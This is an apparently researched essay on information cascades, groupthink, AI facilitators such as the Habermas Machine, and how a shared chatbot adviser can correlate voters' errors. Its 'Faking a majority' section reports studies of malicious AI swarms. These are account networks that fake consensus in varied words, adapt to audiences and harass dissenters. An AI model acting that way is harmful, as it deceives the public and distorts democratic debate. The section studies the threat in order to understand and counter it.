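People can also mislead one another when everyone is only trying to be right. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. Economists set out the theory in 1992.

Suppose the residents of a street put up signs, one after another, for or against a bond measure. The measure is equally likely to be good or bad for the town. Each resident has privately read something about it, and what they read points the right way two times in three. They can see the earlier signs but don't know what anyone else has read. When the evidence is tied, they follow their own reading.

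1. The first resident has nothing else to go on, so her sign matches what she read.
2. If the second resident's reading agrees with her sign, he puts up the same one. If it disagrees, the evidence is one against one, and he follows his own reading. Either way, his sign also matches what he read.
3. If the first two signs both say "for", the third resident can infer that two readings favoured the measure. Even if her own was against it, the count is two to one, which makes the measure good with a probability of two in three. She copies them.
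4. The fourth resident knows that the third would have copied whatever she had read, so he learns nothing from her sign. He faces the same two signs as she did and copies them too, as does everyone after him.

If the first two signs differ, they cancel out, and the third resident starts afresh.

The first two readings are both right with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they differ and the process restarts. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is therefore

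(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Residents who relied only on their own reading would be wrong one time in three, so each has good reason to copy. But copying wastes most of the group's information. If 101 residents voted on their own readings without seeing any signs, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When residents can see the signs, a hundred matching choices may reflect only two people's readings.

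For the same reason, cascades are fragile. Suppose the third resident copies the first two but mentions that her own reading was against the measure. If the fourth resident's reading was also against it, he now counts two readings on each side and follows his own. One such remark can end a cascade, much as having one ally made Asch's participants less likely to conform.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this game with the same odds in 1997, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. But when Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 such experiments in 2010, he found that people go against their own information less often than they should, and less often than the theory assumes. Most voters choose at about the same time and in secret, so the model better fits choices made publicly and in sequence, such as endorsements or state primaries. A cascade also differs from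 groupthink because the residents don't need to know or like one another.

In this example, someone could also manipulate the whole street by planting the first two signs without arousing suspicion, since those signs would determine all the rest.

### Groups of machines

Experiments that replaced Asch's confederates with robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) lists one that found no significant conformity, another that found conformity, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist. More recent experiments have used groups of chatbots.

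In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, which used scripts and OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants knew the agents were AI. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of agents differed.

People who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who heard everything from one agent moved 0.16 points away. Three agents also had more influence than one on video games, but the number of agents made no difference on self-driving cars. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, as in Asch's experiments, and some people reacted against the five. These results are tentative because each group had only about 30 people.

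In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents, and varied whether the agents agreed with the participant. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In the third, the two supporters switched sides one after the other.

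Unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest on the factual claims, as would be expected if people treated agreement as information. Opinions on values changed less, and did so less consistently. The gradual switch left people more confident by the end, as if evidence had been building up. But the clearest results are for how far people moved, regardless of direction, and some moved away from the agents. When the agents sounded scripted, participants often suspected coordination and became surer of their original view.

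Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used questions with right answers so they could tell useful agreement from harmful agreement. In the main study, 260 people recruited on a Japanese website predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

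Three advisers improved accuracy by three or four percentage points over one on two of the tasks, and five did no better than three. What mattered more was whether the three agreed:

| Task | Switched to the advisers' answer: all agreed | One dissented | Kept a right answer when most or all advisers were wrong: all agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
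| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

On two of the tasks, people were about twice as likely, or more, to keep a correct answer when a single adviser dissented. The researchers did not assign the disagreements at random, so the cases with a dissenter may also have differed in other ways. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because advisers who work independently are more likely to be right when they agree. On average, making the advisers seem more human had no effect on accuracy.

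How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether the advisers are independent. If three independent advisers are each right two times in three and all agree, they are right eight times in nine, whereas three copies of the same adviser are still right only two times in three. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can set up several agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents doesn't indicate how accurate they are. The number still influenced participants in their study.

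Together, these three experiments suggest that people respond to agreement among machines, mostly because they take it as a sign that the machines are right. People who know they are talking to software have less reason to fear its disapproval, although some of Song's participants reported pressure to fit in. None of the experiments compared a group of machines with an equally large group of people; the one on moral dilemmas compared six people with one machine.

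### Faking a majority

Software that passes for human could exploit both motives. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about "malicious AI swarms" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026). These are networks of AI-controlled accounts that, with little human supervision, keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words, and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of automated accounts tended to post near-identical messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

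The main worry is what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus. Accounts in an AI swarm could voice the same opinion in many communities, adapting to each community's style and liking one another's posts, to make a rare view seem common. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers, describes this in *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, as a shift from persuading people to manipulating perceived social norms. A swarm would not need good arguments if people took its size as evidence or were afraid to contradict it.

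Parts of this are well established. People conform to unanimous groups, Sarközi's participants responded to two people who did not exist, and coordinated accounts exist. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 American presidential election. A company quoted in WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) said that, by its own classification, inauthentic accounts posted up to one in four replies on X during peak periods of Georgia's race for governor. Inauthentic accounts are not necessarily run by AI.

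None of this shows that a swarm has changed opinions in an election. Schroeder and colleagues call their account of the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms reward and police such activity. They also cite Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run operations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a later paper on the risks in Africa, describes fully automated campaigns as less likely than those run by people and AI together, because effective operations still depend on local networks.

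Sceptics doubt that AI will have such large effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated its influence on elections and that traditional sources of influence mattered more in 2024. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* adds that political views are hard to change and that messages have to compete for scarce attention. Scarce attention limits swarms too, since a thousand accounts that nobody reads can't look like a majority. But a fake majority could make people keep quiet without changing their minds, so the difficulty of changing views is a weaker objection here. Simon and Altay were writing about AI and elections in general, before the article appeared in *Science*.

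Propaganda may have aims other than changing opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, an effect that an experiment measuring only opinions would miss. It is also possible to fake a majority without a network of accounts. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm admitted in August 2026 that it had made up survey results in two prominent races.

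If Asch's findings carry over to social media, a swarm might need only three or four accounts in a conversation to have most of its effect, but one real person who disagreed could undo much of it. Driving dissenters away would therefore help a swarm, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass critics. They also warn that people may mistake real users for bots. A resident who reads fifty comments against a bond measure might dismiss them all as fake, even if most came from her neighbours.

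## Groupthink in decision-making groups

Groupthink is a theory of how groups such as cabinets, party committees and campaign staffs make bad decisions. Their members know one another, have to reach a joint decision and will keep working together afterwards, whereas Asch's participants sat among strangers and had nothing to decide together.

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* magazine in 1952, borrowing from the "doublethink" of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Whyte criticized American managers who not only conformed but believed the group's values were right and good. The psychologist Irving Janis reintroduced the word in 1971, without citing Whyte, and gave it its present meaning in a book published in 1972 and revised in 1982. Janis wanted to explain how capable advisers could approve a disastrous policy without seriously testing it.

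### From cohesion to fiasco

Janis's model is a chain of causes:

1. The group is cohesive, meaning that its members like one another and value belonging. It also has structural faults: it is cut off from outside experts, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no methodical way of comparing alternatives, or its members all think alike. And it is under stress, with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.
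2. Members start to care more about agreeing than about getting the decision right.
3. Eight symptoms appear. Members think the group can't fail and don't question its morality. They explain away warnings and dismiss opponents as evil, weak or stupid. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and press anyone who objects to fall into line. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.
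4. The group decides badly. It considers few options, looks for little information, ignores the risks of its favourite and makes no backup plan.

Janis thought that groupthink required cohesion but that cohesion alone did not cause it. A close-knit group that encouraged dissent could avoid it.

Janis's main example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's new and confident team had inherited the plan from the Eisenhower administration. Janis argued that they accepted the CIA's assumptions too easily, including the claim that Castro's air force was ineffective. The plan also assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to mountains about 80 miles away, across swamps. Senator J. William Fulbright objected, but the team went ahead.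 The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had put his doubts in writing but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert, acting as a mindguard, told Schlesinger to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

Eighteen months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy invited outside experts, split his advisers into subgroups and stayed away from some meetings. Janis considered this a model of how to avoid groupthink.

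Later historical work has weakened the main example, the Bay of Pigs invasion. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy consulted more outside experts than Janis thought, and relied more on his own reading of the situation than on his advisers' consensus. If so, the invasion may have resulted more from Kennedy's misjudgement than from the group's.

### Cases chosen by their outcomes

Janis developed his theory by comparing four fiascos with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis. The fiascos were the Bay of Pigs, the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea and the escalation in Vietnam. He later added the Watergate cover-up. He already knew how each case had ended when he chose it and looked for symptoms of groupthink.

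Choosing cases this way can make a harmless feature look dangerous. Suppose 80 of 100 advisory groups are cohesive, and a tenth of the cohesive groups and a tenth of the others make a disastrous decision. Eight of the ten disasters will come from cohesive groups. A researcher who studied only the disasters might blame cohesion, even though it made no difference.

Clark McCauley's 1989 reanalysis shows how poorly the conditions separate good decisions from bad ones. McCauley treated the missile crisis as two decisions, a hasty one to respond with force and a careful one to choose a naval blockade. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports how many of eight conditions for groupthink McCauley found in each case:

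| Decision | Classified as groupthink? | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Yes | 8 |
| Vietnam escalation | Yes | 6 |
| Missile crisis: use force | Yes | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | 5 |
| Invasion of North Korea | Yes | 5 |
| Missile crisis: blockade | No | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | No | 4 |
| Pearl Harbor | Yes | 3 |

The decision to blockade Cuba met as many of Janis's conditions for groupthink as the Bay of Pigs did, and the Marshall Plan met more than Pearl Harbor. McCauley concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were the group's isolation, a leader who promotes one option, and members who are too similar. He also found that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, people agreed publicly without being privately convinced, whereas Janis had thought of groupthink mainly as sincere agreement.

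In 1979 Philip Tetlock tested the theory more systematically by analysing the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases did, as Janis would predict, but they were no more negative about their opponents.

In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues rated how well various descriptions of group behaviour matched historians' accounts of ten cases. The ratings supported Janis's original classification. Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also counted as groupthink, but President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not, so the method did not label every failure as groupthink. Agreement-seeking was strongly linked to structural faults but only weakly to cohesion and stress. It was also linked to the symptoms of groupthink and to poor decision-making.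 But most historians know how a decision turned out, and may describe a group's meetings differently if the decision ended in disaster.

The last step of the chain, from faulty procedure to bad outcome, has some support of its own. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) scored American decision-making in 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, and found that the more faults the process had, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This is evidence that careless procedures lead to worse outcomes, but not that friendship among advisers causes the carelessness.

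### What laboratory tests found

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, but there have been few. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, about one a year since Janis's book. They attribute the small number to the difficulty of studying groups and the vagueness of the theory, which does not specify whether groupthink needs all the conditions or just gets worse as more of them are present. No published study had supported either version.

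In most experiments on groupthink, researchers made some groups more cohesive by increasing how much members liked one another, and told some leaders to restrict discussion. Cohesion made little difference. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, members of less cohesive groups held back more information, perhaps because people speak more freely among friends. Directive leaders did narrow the discussion, but Turner and Pratkanis found no good evidence that this led to worse decisions.

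Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tested a different idea of cohesion in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They gave some groups a shared label and threatened their members' self-esteem, and the groups that received both made poor decisions. Turner and Pratkanis explain groupthink as an effort to protect the group's image. If they are right, identifying with the team matters more than liking one's colleagues.

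Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made the broadest criticism in 1993, arguing that Janis had generalised from a few unusual cases and arranged the results into too rigid a sequence. His model also assumes that groups meet mainly to find the best decision, but members may instead be protecting a budget or a career. An adviser who keeps quiet to save her job may look like a victim of groupthink while acting rationally. Decades later, Aldag recalled in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that he and Fuller had found at least four meanings of the term in use.

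The evidence therefore doesn't support the full chain, and it counts against cohesion as the main cause. The parts about leadership and procedure are better supported. A leader who speaks first and discourages alternatives can narrow what a group discusses. Most of the experiments combined early statements with other restrictions, but Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) isolated a related effect. People who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. So Janis's advice that leaders should hold back their opinions is sensible even if much of his theory is wrong.

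### Group polarization

Groupthink is easy to confuse with group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way on an issue to lean further that way after discussing it. James Stoner, an MIT student, noticed it in 1961. He asked people how good a start-up's chances would have to be before an engineer should leave a secure job for it. Groups accepted worse odds than their members had, on average, accepted alone. Other researchers then found that groups whose members began cautious became more cautious.

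Suppose five members of a planning board rate a proposed stadium 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each knows a different argument for it. After they share these arguments, each member has five reasons to support the stadium instead of one, and the average rating might rise from 6.8 to 8. Members may also compare themselves with one another and raise their ratings to look like good supporters. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found good evidence for both mechanisms.

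In an experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the views of the two cities' groups were further apart, and views within each group were more alike.

Polarization is a shift toward more extreme opinions, whereas groupthink is a failure to examine a decision. Strangers can polarize each other by exchanging good arguments, and their new position may be better than the old one. A committee can fall into groupthink without anyone's opinion becoming more extreme if its members keep their doubts to themselves. A chatbot could increase polarization by giving a like-minded group more arguments for its side, but one that raised the missing objections might reduce both problems.

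### AI as a leader, a first draft or a dissenter

If the chair opens a meeting by reading out a chatbot's recommendation, it may sway the group as a leader's opening opinion would. If members each consult the chatbot beforehand, they may arrive with versions of the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. But a group can also ask a chatbot to argue against the emerging consensus, so that no member has to risk a friendship or a promotion by doing so.

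*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that even a supposedly neutral chatbot could affect a group's decision. In November 2025, groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. The 675 people in the main experiment each had one discussion without AI, one with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that summarised the discussion, and one with a version that asked for reasons and tried to prevent premature agreement.

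Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high without one. But the facilitator that asked for reasons lowered the average share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the one that summarised lowered it by 3.8. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made some unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them as formal options. These comparisons were exploratory, so the direction of the effect could differ in another group or for another charity.

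Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but speaking turns were divided about as unequally as before. In a smaller experiment with 204 people, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote the least of the models, was also the least popular. People may welcome an AI facilitator that takes over much of the conversation.

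In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got better results on a task with a right answer. They gave 138 groups of three a "hidden profile" puzzle, in which no member has enough information to find the best option alone. Each group chose among three candidates for a university job. Every member saw the same four facts about each candidate, plus two that nobody else saw. Each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by combining their facts.

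GPT-5 posted messages to everyone in a third of the groups and messaged each member privately in another third. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. It was not given the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
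| Private facts shared about that candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Only the messages to the whole group significantly increased the sharing of private facts. Groups whose members received private messages did just as well, apparently partly because they spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were over four times as high with AI. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups agreeing on an answer that one or two members had already found. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from the effects of the summaries and reminders. An earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without reliably making their decisions more accurate.

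An AI dissenter can also challenge another AI. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, groups received a recommendation from a prediction program, and a chatbot argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it.

Unlike the groups discussed above, those in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had a hierarchy. The researchers assigned 96 people to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, a chatbot regularly posted questions that challenged the majority. In another, the junior could also privately send the chatbot objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

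The chatbot's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. When the chatbot passed on the junior member's objections, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The system hid who had made each objection, so juniors may have watched the seniors dismiss their ideas without being able to defend them openly. These results are tentative because the study had only 24 groups and the ranks were artificial.

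A junior participant in a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), was glad that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the decision was the same. An AI dissenter may help most by making it easier for a person to disagree, as the single ally did in Asch's experiments.

An AI dissenter may also be easy to ignore. In Charlan Nemeth's research, people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. When an official risks her career to oppose a war, colleagues can infer that she has strong reasons. They can't infer this when a chatbot objects because someone told it to, so they have to judge its arguments on their merits.

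### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a divided group find a position its members can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and reasoned discussion could produce agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

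Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model wrote many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner of this simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each election had 16 candidates, and the system repeated the process to give the group four statements.
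3. The members ranked the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose a winner.
4. Members privately criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new statements, and the group ranked those too.

The language models were versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 and which is far less capable than current models.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator, with brief training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56 per cent of comparisons and the human's in 44 per cent, a modest advantage over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer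 and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

Members' own opinions also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, all members were on the same side of the issue in 22.8 per cent of groups before deliberating and 38.6 per cent afterwards. Opinions did not converge in this way among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement. But those people did not talk to one another either, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than an ordinary discussion.

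### Agreement that hides dissent

The Habermas Machine removes some of the pressures that Janis described. Members write and vote privately, so they have little reason to censor themselves and nobody can bully them into agreeing. Minority opinions also count in the final text. Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

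Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Members may have heard better arguments for the majority's position, or they may have given way to a well-written statement that seemed to represent everyone's views. Since the questions had no right answers, the results can't show which explanation is correct.

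Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that high ratings for a statement don't show that people have worked through their differences. The machine may have produced wording that nobody minds. For example, people who want very different immigration policies might all endorse a "fair and well-managed" system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related objection that Habermas never meant discussion to be designed with consensus as its goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it.

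The objection matters most when someone outside the group uses the statement. A minister who reads only the final paragraph can't tell whether five people agreed enthusiastically or two gave up. Publishing the votes and criticisms with the statement would largely solve this problem.

The machine also doesn't check facts, so it could turn a group's shared mistake into an eloquent statement. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) treat gathering opinions and managing live discussion as separate jobs for people or other systems. They point out that organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, and call for continuing checks on whether the system represents everyone fairly. Changing the voting rule would be a political choice, since someone has to decide how much weight a minority deserves.

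### When the group is made of AI agents

People using an AI mediator still have to read statements and write replies. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on how many people can take part, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, in which case any agreement would be among the AI representatives.

In Janis's theory of groupthink, members have doubts and hold them back. People sometimes also call easy agreement among AI agents groupthink, but the cause is different. The agents may agree because they were trained on much the same text and so started with similar views.

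Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs in which five AI agents answered survey questions on a topic from a real citizens' assembly. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents also discussed the topic. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before discussion, the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people in the real assemblies. Discussion brought the people slightly closer together, to 17.6, but moved the agents slightly apart, to just under 7. The agents were polite and gave reasons about as well as people do, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

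Flechtner's runs probably exaggerated the similarity by keeping the models' randomness at zero, which makes copies of one model answer more alike. But teams that mixed models from different companies still had a starting distance of only about 9.5. Giving agents the values of real assembly members raised the starting distance to 27.7, more than among people. In those 60 discussions, the agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about what to do, whereas people in the assemblies had moved closer on both.

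## What happens when many voters share one adviser

Flechtner's AI agents agreed because they started with similar views. Voters who consult the same chatbot could also come to hold similar views, even if they never meet. This would weaken one of the main arguments for trusting large electorates, which depends on voters making different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the argument in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is better than half, and one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the results are:

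| Independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, about 551 should choose correctly, though chance typically moves that number by about 16. The majority is wrong only if the number falls to 500 or below, which is very unlikely. Most mistakes cancel out, and the voters' slight tendency to be right decides the result. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

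A secret ballot doesn't make voters' mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they relied on the same evidence. It describes a more realistic theorem in which the evidence sometimes misleads most voters, so larger electorates still do better, but only up to a limit. If everyone relies on the same report about a bond measure, and such reports mislead most readers one time in ten, the majority will be wrong one time in ten, even with a million voters.

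Shared influences don't always have this effect. Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself determine whether voters are independent. For example, a teacher who shows a whole town how to read a budget may make everyone more accurate, while their remaining mistakes stay unrelated.

### When some voters copy the adviser

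In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong added an "opinion leader" to Condorcet's model. Suppose a share s of a large electorate copies one adviser, and the rest decide independently, each with probability p of being right.

1. If the adviser is right, all the followers vote correctly. So do most of the other voters, and the majority is right.
2. If the adviser is wrong, all the followers vote wrongly. The only correct votes come from the other voters, and they make up (1 − s) × p of the total.
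3. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the adviser is wrong, provided that (1 − s) × p is less than a half. Rearranging gives s > 1 − 1/(2p).

If p is 0.55, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. Once more voters than that copy the adviser, the majority is only as reliable as the adviser. The threshold rises quickly as the other voters become more accurate:

| Accuracy of the other voters | Share of followers at which the adviser decides |
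|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |

Suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters copy a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time. The average voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 60 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 80 per cent.

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict among firms. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that overall welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative available to each of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms merely by analogy with farms that all plant one crop. They discuss hiring and lending, where each decision affects a different person. Shared mistakes are a more direct problem in an election,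 because it combines everyone's choices into a single result.

A shared adviser can also make the majority right more often. If voters are right only 45 per cent of the time, because most believe the same myth about foreign trade, a large electorate will almost always be wrong. If more than 9 per cent of them instead copy a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 80 per cent of the time. Whether a shared adviser helps therefore depends partly on how well voters choose without one, which people have long disputed.

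The model simplifies a lot by allowing only two options and treating all the other voters as equally accurate and independent. The followers always copy the adviser, so the 9 per cent does not include people who use a chatbot but make up their own minds.

It also assumes that a correct answer exists. That is reasonable when the question is whether a bond measure would raise property taxes, but less so when it is whether the town should pay them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the question in an election may be ambiguous. Voters in a presidential race might be judging who would best serve the public good, or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

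Shared mistakes can still change a result when the right vote differs from person to person. Suppose a measure would benefit 52 per cent of voters and harm the rest. If 30 per cent of each group vote against their own interests by mistake, the measure still passes, with 50.8 per cent. But if a chatbot misleads a tenth of the people who would benefit, and nobody else makes a mistake, support falls to 46.8 per cent and the measure fails.

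### Counting independent judgements

Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of n people whose errors all have the same correlation with one another is worth fewer than n independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgements divides their variance by n. A correlation of r between the judgements makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1) × r times larger, so the group's average varies as much as that of a smaller, independent group.

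With a million voters and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number of independent voters is about 100. Adding more voters barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation (*Odds Law*, 2026).

An opinion leader also makes voters' errors correlated, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, calculates by how much. Suppose each voter copies the leader with probability s, and the leader is as accurate as everyone else. The correlation between two voters, r, is then s², because their votes are linked only when both copy the leader. If 10 per cent of voters follow the leader, r is 0.01.

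Putting the effective number into Condorcet's theorem can give the wrong answer. When 10 per cent of a million voters copy an adviser, and the adviser and the other voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the effective number is about 100. That many independent voters would produce a correct majority 84 per cent of the time, but here the adviser decides the result, so the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time. If 8 per cent copy the adviser, the effective number is still only 156, yet the majority is almost always right because the followers are too few to change the result.

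The formula measures how much the vote share varies, but the result depends on whether a shared mistake is big enough to push correct votes below half. *Odds Law* makes the same distinction. Shared influences that never push correct votes below half only slow the group's progress towards certainty, but those that do cause mistakes however many people vote.

### Compared with parties and newspapers

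Voters' errors were correlated long before chatbots. Supporters of a party take the same cues, and millions of people watch the same television channel. AI makes the problem worse only if it adds to this correlation or replaces sources that were more varied.

Suppose 40 per cent of voters follow local newspapers. Four papers have equal readerships, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Everyone else is right 55 per cent of the time. The majority will be right if at least two of the papers are, which happens 97 per cent of the time. If all the readers switch to a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, each gets better advice, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. If they had all been watching one television channel that was right 80 per cent of the time, the same switch would make the majority right more often.

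Party loyalty can make a shared adviser more or less powerful. If 45 per cent of voters always back one party and 45 per cent always back the other, only the remaining 10 per cent can change the result. An adviser could decide the election with the votes of 9 per cent of them, which is less than 1 per cent of the electorate. But if one party has the unconditional support of 52 per cent of voters, the adviser can't change the result.

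Nobody has measured whether voters' errors have become more correlated since chatbots arrived. Existing experiments test parts of the argument, mostly outside politics.

### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how shared information affects a crowd's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or, in the control condition, nothing about the others' answers.

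The students' first guesses varied widely. There had been 198 murders, but a few enormous guesses raised the average to 838. The geometric mean, which gives very high guesses less weight, was 174. When students saw one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

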